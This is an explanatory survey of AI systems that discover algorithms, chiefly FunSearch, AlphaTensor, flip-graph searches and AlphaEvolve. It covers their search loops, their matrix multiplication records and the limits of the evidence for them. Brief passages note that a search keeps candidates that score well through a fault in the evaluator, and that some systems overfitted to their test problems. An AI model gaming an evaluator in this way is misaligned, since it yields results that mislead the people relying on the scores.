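# Algorithms and Optimizations Discovered by AI in Computing and Machine Learning

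## How a machine searches for better algorithms, and how its finds are tested

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that turns an input into a result, such as sorting a list, multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers), or deciding which computer in a data centre runs which job. People have designed nearly all the algorithms in use, but since the 1980s researchers have also written programs that search for them. Since 2022, these programs have found matrix multiplication methods, sorting routines, scheduling rules and ways of training neural networks that work better than the existing ones.

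One small example is online bin packing, in which items of various sizes arrive one at a time and each must go immediately into a bin of fixed capacity, using as few bins as possible. Companies face this problem when they cut material to order or assign jobs to machines, and they mostly rely on two rules of thumb. First fit puts the item in the first bin with room, and best fit puts it in the bin with the least room in which it still fits. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called FunSearch that started from best fit and rewrote it repeatedly, keeping versions that packed well. The resulting rules typically use the tightest bin only when the item almost fills it. Otherwise they choose a roomier bin, which avoids leaving small gaps that will never be filled. On four standard test sets,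 best fit used 4.94% to 6.06% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while the new rule used 2.47% to 5.30% more. On simulated sequences of 100,000 items, with sizes that resemble real scheduling data, the excess fell from 3.79% to 0.03%.

Such a result counts as a discovery when an automated search finds a method that beats a stated baseline (the existing method used for comparison) on a stated measure. In bin packing, the measure is excess bins and the baselines are first fit and best fit. Romera-Paredes and colleagues mention older work in which evolved rules with a memory of earlier items also outperformed best fit, but their main results table includes no such rule. They showed that FunSearch beat the rules most people use, which is a weaker claim than beating the best rule anyone had found.

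### The search loop

Every search of this kind repeats the same cycle. A proposer produces a candidate, which is one program, formula or setting. A second program, the evaluator, checks whether the candidate works and scores it. The search then keeps or discards the candidate, and those it keeps shape the next proposals. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, divides this work between a generator and an evaluator. The user typically supplies the evaluator.

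*AdaEva* (2026) gives the standard version in symbols. The search holds a population of M candidates, generates new ones from them, pools old and new, and keeps the M with the best average score

g(h) = (1/|S|) · Σ q(h; x), summed over all x in S,

where h is a candidate, S is a set of test problems and q(h; x) is the quality of the answer that h gives on problem x. In bin packing x would be one sequence of items, and q would depend on how many bins h used for it.

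To use FunSearch for bin packing, researchers write an evaluator and a skeleton program that does the routine work of packing. The system changes only the function that ranks the bins for the next item. In each round, it draws two earlier versions of that function from its store, labels them v0 and v1 in order of score, and has a language model write v2. The evaluator runs v2 on the test problems and discards it if it exceeds its time or memory limit or gives an invalid answer. Otherwise, the system stores v2 with its score. Romera-Paredes and colleagues drew on the order of a million samples from the model, typically with 15 processes generating programs and 150 scoring them.

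A search that always builds on its current best candidate tends to get stuck on an early success. FunSearch therefore splits its programs into "islands" that evolve separately. Every four hours, it deletes every program on the worse half of the islands and restarts each of those islands from the top program of a surviving one. Within an island, the system groups programs whose scores match on every test and picks a group with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the group's score and T is a "temperature". The lower T is, the more the choice favors high-scoring groups. Within the chosen group, the system is more likely to pick shorter programs.

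Luck still plays a large part, and how large depends on the problem. Every FunSearch run on bin packing beat the baseline. FunSearch also set a record for cap sets, which are collections of grid points with no three in a line, but only 4 of 140 runs found the record set of 512 points in eight dimensions. Readers can't see that difference if a paper reports only its best run. The whole search also depends on the evaluator, because a candidate that scores well through a fault in the scoring program is kept like any other.

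### Loss, gradient, optimizer, kernel

Many of the searches aim at the training of neural networks, and one way of proposing candidates borrows its mathematics from there.

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. Training starts from more or less arbitrary weights and improves them step by step. At each step the network processes some examples, and a loss function condenses its errors into a single number that training tries to make small. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into a change of the weights. The simplest one, gradient descent, moves each weight a little way against its gradient:

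new w = w − η · g,

with g the gradient and η the step size. Take a network with one weight and the loss (w − 3)². The gradient is 2(w − 3). Starting from w = 0 with η = 0.1, the gradient is −6, so w moves to 0.6 and the loss drops from 9 to 5.76. The next step takes w to 1.08 and the loss to about 3.69. Optimizers in actual use add refinements, such as a running average of past gradients or a separate step size for each weight, and those refinements are things a search can look for.

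Most of the arithmetic in training is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. It runs on GPUs (chips first built for graphics) or TPUs (Google's chips for AI). A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on these chips. Two kernels can give the same answer at very different speeds, depending on how they divide the work and move data through memory.

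### Ways to propose a candidate

The oldest approach is to try every program, or to change programs at random. A superoptimizer searches for the shortest or fastest machine code that computes a given function, and an exhaustive one tries all the short instruction sequences in order. If it finishes a given length without finding a match, no program of that length in its instruction set computes the function. Other proposers do not offer this guarantee. But the number of candidates grows exponentially with program length. With 100 choices per instruction, there are 10 billion programs of five instructions and 10²⁰ of ten. Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the search space for the cap set problem in eight dimensions at around 3¹⁶⁰⁰. Genetic programming alters and recombines programs at random and keeps the good ones, without trying every possibility. Its designers have to choose the permitted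 alterations by hand for each problem, and choosing them well takes considerable knowledge of what the answer might look like.

Reinforcement learning builds a candidate algorithm through a series of choices and gives a reward for the outcome. A neural network makes the choices, and training makes those that led to high reward more likely next time. In DeepMind's AlphaTensor, each choice adds one multiplication to a method for multiplying matrices, and methods that need fewer multiplications earn a higher reward, as Chen and Jiang (2026) explain in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*. Before the search can start, someone must recast the problem as a game with states, moves and a score.

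Gradient-based meta-learning suits candidates that consist of numbers instead of code. Suppose an optimizer has adjustable settings θ. The search trains a small network with it for some number of steps and records the final loss, J(θ). Each step is ordinary arithmetic, so the search can use calculus to find how a small change in each setting would affect J. It moves θ in the direction that lowers J, then repeats the process over many training tasks. This outer level of learning adjusts the rule that the inner level uses to adjust the network's weights. Each outer step requires a stretch of inner training, and over a long stretch the gradient can grow or shrink until it is useless. The learned rule may also be hard to read. Romera-Paredes and colleagues cite as an advantage of FunSearch that its rules are ordinary code, which engineers can inspect and deploy more easily than a neural network.

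The newest kind of proposer is a language model that rewrites programs. Because it has learned common patterns from human code, its edits are far more likely to run and make sense than random ones, and nobody needs to design them in advance. This branch has grown quickly, and *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) cites a catalogue of more than 180 papers. In most of these systems, the model answers one prompt at a time inside a search procedure that people fixed beforehand. *AgentDiscover* (2026) belongs to a more recent group that hands much of the search to a coding agent, a language model that can run programs, read the errors and try again. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) compared the two styles on packing 26 circles into a square, with a budget of 40 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model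 reads and writes). Fewer candidates with more thought behind each one scored higher than many quick ones, but a single puzzle is weak evidence for a general rule.

Researchers disagree about how much elaborate search methods add. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, with two simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, spending $20 per method per problem. The simplest method, which asks a model for many independent programs and takes the best, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other, which works in rounds and shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran, did so on six. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so these counts could change. On one problem, where the goal was to lower a bound, the people who set up the search contributed more than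 the search did. Search within the usual formulation had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the formulation by hand, all three methods reached 0.3482.

A higher score also doesn't show what kind of improvement the search made. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems and sorted the edits by type. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure were among the most likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. So a machine-found method may contain a new idea, or it may be a known method with better settings. Both meet the definition of a discovery and can be useful, but only the first adds to what people know about algorithms.

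### From a faster part to a faster whole

Most finds speed up one part of a larger job. Amdahl's law, after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument in 1967, gives the effect on the whole. Let the original job take one unit of time, let f be the share of that time spent in the improved part, and let s be the factor by which that part gets faster. The rest of the job still takes 1 − f. The improved part now takes f/s. Dividing the old time by the new gives the overall speed-up:

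S = 1/((1 − f) + f/s).

If a part takes 10% of the time and becomes twice as fast, the new total is 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95 of the original, so S = 1/0.95, or about 1.05, and the whole job runs about 5% faster. Even if that part took no time, the job would run only about 11% faster, since 1/0.90 is about 1.11.

Repeating the improvement brings less each time. Once the part has doubled in speed, it accounts for 5.3% of the remaining running time, and a second doubling speeds up the job by another 2.7%. Continued progress therefore means improving other parts. The formula assumes that the job stays the same size and that the rest of it runs as before. The second assumption may fail if, for example, the faster part now competes with other parts for memory. In addition, f must be measured as a share of running time, because a routine that a program calls constantly can still have a small f if each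 call is short.

### Kinds of evidence

A proof can establish that a method gives the right answer on every input and how many operations it needs, but not how fast the method runs on a real machine. Google's agents, for instance, wrote routines for quantum computers, along with proofs, and Lean, a system that checks proofs mechanically, confirmed that each routine did its task within the stated resources. The team did not demonstrate the routines' performance on quantum hardware, according to Exame's *IA do Google reduz em até 290 vezes recursos exigidos por cálculo* (2026).

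A proof also covers only the exact statement it proves, which matters for OpenAI's recent claim about matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes roughly n to the power ω arithmetic operations when n is large. The schoolbook method gives an exponent of 3, Volker Strassen's 1969 method gives about 2.81, and by 2024 the best known value was 2.371055. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ω is at most 9/4, and on 24 November that it is also at least 9/4, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 再度抛出重要数学成果* (2026). Together, these results would establish that ω is exactly 9/4. An unnamed internal model wrote the November manuscript. OpenAI also published a Lean version, but it leaves out methods that use division, which the written proof includes, according to the Russian outlet iXBT's *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026). No independent review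 had been announced at that point, and OpenAI warns that its mathematical manuscripts still need checking. Even a correct proof would not make today's computers faster, because the exponent concerns matrices that grow without limit, while speed at practical sizes depends on constant factors, memory access and the layout of the chip.

A timed benchmark measures speed directly, but only on one machine with one set of inputs, so the gain may differ on other machines or inputs. The bin-packing result has a similar limit, although it measures the number of bins used rather than time. Testing on new problems helps, because a search can tune its candidates to the problems it scores them on. Pelleriti and colleagues used hidden tests to rescore programs written for a set of coding contests, and found that two of the four systems had overfitted in this way on at least 30% of the problems.

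In a training experiment, researchers train networks with the new method and with the old one and compare the results. This can show a gain at the sizes and settings they tried, but the gain may not hold in a network a hundred times larger. The new method can also appear better only because the researchers tuned the old one carelessly.

Contests make it less likely that a new method is compared with a poorly tuned baseline. Competitors work under fixed public rules, such as training a given small model to a given quality in the least time, so they have good reason to tune the baseline well. But a winning entry may work only on that task.

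A production record shows that a method works on a company's real workload over months or years, but outsiders usually can't verify the size of the gain. A scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve had been in use for more than a year by May 2025 and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, according to Google DeepMind's own report, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

A growth model is a set of equations describing how better algorithms might speed up the search for even better ones. Researchers can use it to work out what follows from assumptions about, for example, how quickly new ideas become harder to find, but not to show that those assumptions are true.

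## AlphaTensor's matrix multiplication methods, which can be proved correct

Write the entries of two 2×2 matrices A and B, row by row, as a₁ to a₄ and b₁ to b₄, and the entries of their product as c₁ to c₄. The schoolbook rule multiplies the rows of A by the columns of B, so c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, which makes eight. In 1969 Strassen showed that seven are enough. His method first computes

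m₁ = (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄)

m₂ = (a₃ + a₄)b₁

m₃ = a₁(b₂ − b₄)

m₄ = a₄(b₃ − b₁)

m₅ = (a₁ + a₂)b₄

m₆ = (a₃ − a₁)(b₁ + b₂)

m₇ = (a₂ − a₄)(b₃ + b₄)

and then combines these products:

c₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇

c₂ = m₃ + m₅

c₃ = m₂ + m₄

c₄ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆

To check c₁, multiply out its four products:

(a₁b₁ + a₁b₄ + a₄b₁ + a₄b₄) + (a₄b₃ − a₄b₁) − (a₁b₄ + a₂b₄) + (a₂b₃ + a₂b₄ − a₄b₃ − a₄b₄).

Everything cancels except a₁b₁ + a₂b₃, which is the right answer.

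The method is not worth using on two small matrices, because it takes 18 additions and subtractions where the schoolbook rule takes four. It helps with large ones because the entries can themselves be matrices. In every product, the factor from A is to the left of the factor from B, so the algebra never relies on xy = yx, which is not generally true of matrices. The method can therefore divide two n × n matrices into quarters and multiply them using seven products of half-size matrices. It can compute each of those products the same way, down to single numbers. If n = 2ᵏ, this takes 7ᵏ multiplications instead of 8ᵏ. Since k = log₂ n, 7ᵏ equals n to the power log₂ 7, which is about 2.807. For n = 1,024, that means about 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion. The number of additions and subtractions is 6(7ᵏ − 4ᵏ), which grows at the same rate, so including them does not change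 the exponent.

A method that multiplies n × n matrices with R multiplications, without changing the order of factors, gives an exponent of log R / log n. A method for 4 × 4 matrices therefore beats Strassen's exponent if it needs fewer than 49 multiplications.

### A method as a sum of terms

To search for such methods, researchers represent matrix multiplication as a three-dimensional array of numbers, or tensor. For 2×2 matrices, the tensor has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 positions. Position (i, j, k) holds a 1 if the product aᵢbⱼ is a term in cₖ, and a 0 otherwise.

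Each multiplication in a method corresponds to three lists of numbers, u, v and w. The list u gives the share of each entry of A in the left factor, v does the same for B in the right factor, and w gives the weight with which the product enters each c. Take m₅ = (a₁ + a₂)b₄, which counts negatively in c₁ and positively in c₂. Here u = (1, 1, 0, 0), v = (0, 0, 0, 1) and w = (−1, 1, 0, 0). The term u⊗v⊗w is the tensor with uᵢ · vⱼ · wₖ at position (i, j, k). A method with R multiplications is correct exactly when its R terms add up to the multiplication tensor:

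T = u⁽¹⁾⊗v⁽¹⁾⊗w⁽¹⁾ + … + u⁽ᴿ⁾⊗v⁽ᴿ⁾⊗w⁽ᴿ⁾.

Position (1, 4, 1), for example, stands for the coefficient of a₁b₄ in c₁, which should be 0. In Strassen's method, m₁ contributes 1, m₅ contributes −1 and the other five terms contribute 0, so the sum is 0. If all 64 sums are correct, the method works for every pair of 2×2 matrices, regardless of how it was found. For 4×4 matrices there are 16³ = 4,096 sums, which a computer can check almost instantly.

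The smallest possible R is the tensor's rank. For 2×2 matrices it is 7, because Shmuel Winograd proved that six multiplications are not enough. For 3×3 matrices the best known method, from 1976, uses 23 multiplications, and nobody knows whether that is the minimum. Finding the rank of a three-dimensional tensor is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it quickly in all cases.

### How AlphaTensor searches

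In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search for terms into a single-player game. Their program, AlphaTensor, is based on AlphaZero, which DeepMind had built to play chess, Go and shogi.

At the start of the game, the board is the full tensor T. In each move, the player chooses three lists u, v and w of integers from −2 to 2, subtracts the term u⊗v⊗w from the board, and loses one point. When only zeros remain, the moves form a correct method with one multiplication per move. If the board hasn't reached zero after 125 moves, the game ends and the player loses more points, based on an upper bound on the number of terms still needed. For 4×4 matrices each list has 16 entries, so every turn offers 5⁴⁸ possible moves, which is more than 10³³, compared with a few hundred in Go.

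No program can go through that many moves, so a neural network proposes some. It takes the current tensor and the latest moves as input. It outputs a probability distribution over next moves, from which AlphaTensor draws 32 candidates, and a prediction of the points from the rest of the game. A tree search then looks ahead with up to 800 simulations. It favors moves that have a high probability, have led to good predictions, and haven't been tried often. Only the best game matters in the end, so the search uses an optimistic prediction, taken from the top quarter of the network's predicted range. Finished games become training data for the network.

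The network also trains on artificial examples. Decomposing a tensor is hard, but Fawzi and colleagues could easily build one with a known decomposition by adding up random terms, and they made five million of these. They also expressed each target tensor in 100,000 random bases, which amounts to replacing the matrix entries with fixed linear combinations of them. Changing the basis doesn't change the rank, and a solution in any basis converts back into a solution of the original problem, so AlphaTensor needed to solve only one of the 100,000 versions.

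Much of AlphaTensor's performance depended on these additions. Fawzi and colleagues tested this by removing them one at a time, on 4×4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic. The full system found methods with 49 multiplications. Without the changes of basis, its best method needed 58, and without the artificial examples it needed 64, the same as the schoolbook method. Training on many sizes together also helped. In arithmetic modulo 2, a version trained only on 4×4 matrices got down to 49 multiplications for that size, while one trained on all sizes up to 5×5 got down to 47. The main training run took about a week, with 64 TPU cores for the learning and 1,600 processes playing games.

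Sun and Li (2024), in *OpenTensor*, rebuilt AlphaTensor outside DeepMind and report that their version also finds efficient methods. They changed how it generates artificial examples because the original procedure led it to overestimate ranks.

### What it found, and in which arithmetic

The search ran in ordinary arithmetic and in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. The table gives the number of multiplications for the matrix sizes where Fawzi and colleagues report an improvement. It also includes the results in ordinary arithmetic for 4×4 and 5×5 matrices.

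| Matrices | Arithmetic | Schoolbook | Best known before | AlphaTensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 by 4×4 | modulo 2 | 64 | 49 | 47 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | modulo 2 | 125 | 98 | 96 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | ordinary | 64 | 49 | 49 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | ordinary | 125 | 98 | 98 |
| 3×4 by 4×5 | ordinary and modulo 2 | 60 | 48 | 47 |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | ordinary and modulo 2 | 80 | 64 | 63 |
| 4×5 by 5×5 | ordinary and modulo 2 | 100 | 80 | 76 |

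AlphaTensor matched the best known method on the other 15 sizes. By combining AlphaTensor's methods, the team also lowered the best known multiplication counts for more than 70 larger sizes, up to 12×12.

The result for 4×4 matrices got the most attention because nobody had beaten two rounds of Strassen's method in more than 50 years. Winograd had a method with 48 multiplications, but it relies on xy = yx and so fails on blocks. AlphaTensor's method lowers the exponent modulo 2 from 2.807 to about 2.778. Its 5×5 method doesn't lower the exponent. Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* points out that it would need to use 91 multiplications to beat Strassen's. Within days, two mathematicians in Linz used a conventional search to reduce the 5×5 count to 95.

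A modulo-2 method doesn't work for the floating-point numbers used in graphics, physics and neural networks. A sum in the method that should be 0 may come to 2, which counts as 0 modulo 2 but is an error with ordinary numbers. Plus and minus are the same modulo 2, so choosing the right signs might repair a method. Fawzi and colleagues searched for such signs with a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. It proved that no choice of signs makes their methods with 47 and 96 multiplications work for ordinary numbers, but this doesn't rule out other methods with those counts. Much of the press missed the distinction between modulo-2 and ordinary arithmetic, according to *Alpha Tensor* (2022), a blog post by a complexity theorist.

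The records in ordinary arithmetic apply to floating-point numbers, but they don't beat Strassen's exponent of 2.807 either. A method that multiplies an n×m matrix by an m×p matrix with R multiplications has an exponent of 3 log R / log(nmp). The 76-multiplication method for 4×5 by 5×5 matrices has an exponent of 2.821, and the other two records are also above Strassen's. An older method by A. V. Smirnov, which multiplies a 3×3 matrix by a 3×6 matrix with 40 multiplications, has an exponent of 2.774. Virginia Vassilevska Williams, who has held the record for the theoretical exponent, told Quanta Magazine that AlphaTensor was "a little overhyped" and described it as another tool.

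One of AlphaTensor's less famous results is a set of methods for multiplying small skew-symmetric matrices by a vector. In a skew-symmetric matrix, each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. Fawzi and colleagues noticed a pattern in AlphaTensor's methods, extended it to matrices of every size n, and proved that the general method is correct. It takes (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications, compared with about n² for earlier methods, and no method can do substantially better for large n.

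### The search for speed on a given chip

AlphaTensor also found more than 14,000 essentially different methods for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications in ordinary arithmetic. These methods differ in speed even though they use the same number of multiplications, and the team ran a separate search for fast ones. Whenever a game ended in a correct method, a server ran it on the target chip, either an Nvidia V100 GPU or a second-generation Google TPU, and the reward included a bonus for speed. The test multiplied two 8,192×8,192 matrices, each divided into a 4×4 grid of blocks. The method specified which combinations of blocks to multiply, and the chip's standard routine carried out those multiplications.

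Fawzi and colleagues report speed-ups as percentages over standard multiplication, which on the GPU is Nvidia's cuBLAS library. They give no times in seconds.

| Chip and matrix size | Two rounds of Strassen | AlphaTensor |
|---|---|---|
| V100 GPU, 8,192 | 4.3% | 8.5% |
| V100 GPU, 20,480 | 21.3% | 23.9% |
| TPU v2, 8,192 | 6.6% | 10.3% |
| TPU v2, 20,480 | 8.4% | 13.9% |

*Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor*, DeepMind's public announcement (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022), advertised methods 10–20% faster than the commonly used ones. The measurements roughly support this, but much of the gain comes from Strassen's idea of 1969. AlphaTensor adds about 3 to 5 percentage points, and only on the kind of chip each method was tuned for. When the team ran each of the two tuned methods on the other chip, the gains fell to 2.8% and 4.4%, about what Strassen's method achieves or less.

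Differences this small are hard to measure because a GPU's clock speed changes as it runs. Fawzi and colleagues found that the same method's measured lead over Strassen's varied from 4% to 11.6%. They therefore alternated between the two methods when timing them, and for the published GPU figures they fixed the clock speed and took the median of 200 runs. The timings exclude moving data to and from the chip's memory, splitting the matrices into blocks, and reassembling the result. The team argues that the block handling would take almost no time in well-written code, but the benchmark doesn't test that.

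### Why fewer multiplications need not mean less time

The fastest methods AlphaTensor found for the GPU and TPU use the same number of multiplications as two rounds of Strassen's method, but more additions. They run faster because the compiler can merge their additions with neighboring operations. So the number of multiplications, which the main search minimized, is only a rough guide to running time.

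Additions account for part of the gap. The schoolbook rule takes 2n³ − n² operations if additions count as much as multiplications. One round of Strassen's method takes seven half-size products and 18 half-size additions, which comes to 1.75n³ + 2.75n². That is fewer operations once n is at least 16, but matrices must be far larger for the method to save time on real machines. *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (2025) lists eight earlier implementations on ordinary processors and GPUs, which began to save time at sizes ranging from 896 to 20,000. Many matrix products in a neural network are smaller than that.

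The rest of the gap is mostly memory traffic. To add two blocks, a chip has to fetch two numbers and store one for every addition. When it multiplies two blocks with 2,048 rows and columns, it uses each number in 2,048 multiplications, so good code does a lot of arithmetic per fetch. *Implementing Strassen's Algorithm with CUTLASS on NVIDIA Volta GPUs* (2018) describes a kernel that reduces this traffic by building the extra additions into the multiplication. With it, one round of Strassen's method overtook cuBLAS at size 1,536, where earlier code had needed at least 7,168. AlphaTensor's team compared its methods with a version of Strassen's that went through the same automatic compiler, not with a hand-written kernel like this one.

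Rounding error is another drawback. Suppose a computer keeps eight significant digits, and take a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0, b₂ = 1 and b₄ = 1,000,000,000. The schoolbook rule gives c₂ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₄ = 1. Strassen's method starts with b₂ − b₄, which rounds to −1,000,000,000, and then adds m₅ = 1,000,000,000, so c₂ comes out as 0. Such errors grow with each round, especially beyond two. A standard factor in the error bound, where lower is better, is 144 for two rounds of Strassen's method. Fawzi and colleagues give a range from 136 to 1,046 for AlphaTensor's 49-multiplication methods. The method with the lowest factor is therefore slightly safer than Strassen's in theory, even though the search didn't aim for accuracy.

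At the chip maker AMD, D'Alberto (2023) wrote a tool that turns any matrix multiplication method of this kind into running code, and used it to test the new methods. *Strassen's Matrix Multiplication Algorithm Is Still Faster* concludes that Strassen's original is still the top choice on modern GPUs. This doesn't strictly contradict DeepMind's timings, because D'Alberto used double precision and DeepMind used shorter number formats. But it suggests that a lead of a few percent doesn't carry over well to other settings.

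It is unclear whether any widely used library includes an AlphaTensor method. The team released code for its GPU and TPU methods, but Communications of the ACM described the results as "more theoretical than practical at this point", and D'Alberto found little published work that implements or applies the methods. Developers who added one to a library would probably have to repeat the search for each new generation of chips.

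## AlphaEvolve and the matrix multiplication records set after AlphaTensor

Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, two mathematicians in Linz, cut AlphaTensor's multiplication count for 5×5 matrices modulo 2 from 96 to 95. They built on DeepMind's work, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind AlphaTensor record for matrix multiplication held for a good week* (2022). Their program started from AlphaTensor's method and needed only seconds to improve on it. The program also set records without using AlphaTensor's results, and later versions have set many more.

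### Flip graphs

Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*, start from a method that is already correct and change it in small steps that keep it correct. One kind of step, a flip, is possible whenever two multiplications share a factor. The schoolbook rule for 2×2 matrices includes

c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃

c₂ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₄

and two of these products share the factor a₁. A flip replaces a₁b₁ with p = a₁(b₁ + b₂) and keeps q = a₁b₂, which gives

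c₁ = p − q + a₂b₃

c₂ = q + a₂b₄.

Since p − q = a₁b₁, the answer is the same, and so is the number of multiplications. But the flip has created a new factor, b₁ + b₂, and after many flips some of the multiplications may become redundant. For example, if a method computes a₁b₁, a₁b₂ and a₁(b₁ + b₂), it can drop the third, which is the sum of the other two. This step, called a reduction, is possible whenever several multiplications share one factor and one of their other factors is a combination of the rest.

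The flip graph has a point for every correct method and a line for every flip or reduction, and the search is a random walk along the lines. For 2×2 matrices modulo 2, the part of the graph around the schoolbook rule has 272 points, and Strassen's method is eight steps from that rule. For 3×3 matrices, nearly 600,000 methods lie four steps from the schoolbook rule, and none of them allows a reduction. But more than 95% of walks limited to ten million steps reached the record of 23 multiplications, though none reached 22. A walk of a hundred million steps takes minutes and almost no memory, whereas AlphaTensor needed a week of training.

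On larger matrices, single walks tend to get stuck. Kauers and Moosbauer therefore collected 20,000 methods with the same number of multiplications, walked from randomly chosen ones until they had 20,000 methods with one multiplication fewer, and repeated this. They worked modulo 2, where there are fewer possible factors and two multiplications are more likely to share a factor. They then tried to convert the results to ordinary numbers by extending each method to arithmetic modulo 4, then modulo 8, and so on. Each extension requires solving a system of linear equations, and if the system has no solution, the method can't be extended.

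None of their more than 100,000 methods for 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications passed the first extension, and neither did any of their more than 30,000 methods for 5×5 matrices with 95. One 5×5 method with 97 multiplications did convert to ordinary arithmetic, where the record had been 98. For multiplying 4×4 by 4×5 matrices, AlphaTensor had needed 63 multiplications, and they reduced this to 60 modulo 2 and 62 in ordinary arithmetic. All of these searches began from the schoolbook rule except the one that reached 95. The 5×5 search that began from the schoolbook rule stopped at 97, so the record of 95 depended on AlphaTensor.

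*GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F_2* (2026) describes the work that followed. An extra type of step made every method reachable from every other and led to another 5×5 record. Moosbauer and Michael Poole then restricted the search to methods with certain symmetries, which makes the graph much smaller but excludes every method without them. By early 2025 the restricted search had found methods that use 93 multiplications for 5×5 matrices and 153 for 6×6. Kauers and Isaac Wood added steps between matrix sizes in *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025), so a good method for one size can be the starting point for another. *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026) lists further methods from this line of work, some with exponents below Strassen's.

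### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind itself next turned to language models. In FunSearch, the bin-packing system from the first section, a model rewrites a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, and each test must finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve, which followed in May 2025, can change hundreds of lines across a whole file, in any programming language, and its tests can run for hours on many chips. It needs thousands of samples from the models, while FunSearch needed millions. The computer scientist Ernest Davis considers the basic idea the same, with significant technical extensions. He counts thirteen mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve succeeded, compared with four for FunSearch. When he wrote, nobody outside Google could use AlphaEvolve. Others have since built similar open-source systems, such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve.

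To start a run, the user supplies code in which special comment lines mark the blocks that AlphaEvolve may change. The rest of the code stays fixed. The initial version of the marked blocks must run, but it can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number. The user also writes the evaluator, which may return several scores for each candidate.

For each new candidate, AlphaEvolve assembles a prompt containing the program to improve, several earlier programs with their scores, and instructions on how to propose changes. Users can add background, such as equations or research papers, and alternative wordings, from which the system picks at random to get more varied answers. The language model also writes instructions for itself, and AlphaEvolve evolves these "meta prompts" in a separate database, much as it evolves the programs.

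In the 2025 experiments, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash generated most of the suggestions, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed better ones. A model normally returns a list of replacements, each with the exact lines to remove and the lines to put in their place. For short programs, it can rewrite the whole block.

The evaluator can test candidates in stages, giving harder tests only to those that do well on small, easy ones, so the system wastes little time on broken programs. One full evaluation may take around 100 hours of computing, which AlphaEvolve spreads over many machines. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to measure with code, such as simplicity. Google DeepMind found that scoring candidates on several measures often improves the result even when the user cares about only one, possibly because programs that do well in different ways give the models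 more varied examples.

AlphaEvolve stores scored programs in a database and draws on them as examples for later prompts. The database combines islands, as in FunSearch, with MAP-Elites, which sorts programs into categories and keeps the best of each. An unusual program can therefore survive even if its score is below the overall best.

To find out which parts of AlphaEvolve matter, the team removed or restricted them one at a time on the matrix multiplication problem. One version always gave the model the same starting program, so improvements couldn't accumulate. The others left out the background in the prompt, left out the meta prompts, let the model change only the loss function, or used only a small language model. All five did clearly worse than the full system. On a second problem, about packing spheres, the team tested only the first two versions, and both again did worse. The team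 ran each version three times and published the results as curves of a combined score, which don't show how many multiplications each part saves.

### A program that searches for multiplication methods

AlphaEvolve didn't write multiplication methods itself. It improved a program that searches for them by gradient descent. That program fixes a number of terms R, fills the lists u, v and w with random numbers, and adjusts them to reduce the loss

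L = Σ |Tᵢⱼₖ − (uᵢ⁽¹⁾vⱼ⁽¹⁾wₖ⁽¹⁾ + … + uᵢ⁽ᴿ⁾vⱼ⁽ᴿ⁾wₖ⁽ᴿ⁾)|²,

where the sum runs over all positions (i, j, k) of the multiplication tensor T. When L is exactly zero, the lists form a correct method with R multiplications. Gradient descent usually only gets close to zero, with entries such as 0.4998, so the evaluator rounds every entry to the nearest whole or half number before it tests the method. A search program scores well if it reaches a low R and does so from many random starts.

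The team supplied a standard program of this kind, and 15 rounds of edits produced the version that found the 4×4 method. The edits added random noise to the gradients, the entries and the target, and occasionally replaced entries with random values to help the search escape dead ends. They also added a penalty for large entries and a second penalty, which grows during the search, for entries far from whole or half numbers. Most of these techniques are familiar from neural network training, but nobody had tried this combination on this problem. The published edits show that the code they replaced already worked with complex numbers, so the researchers seem to have made that choice. For some other sizes, the team got better results by putting more of its own ideas into the starting program.

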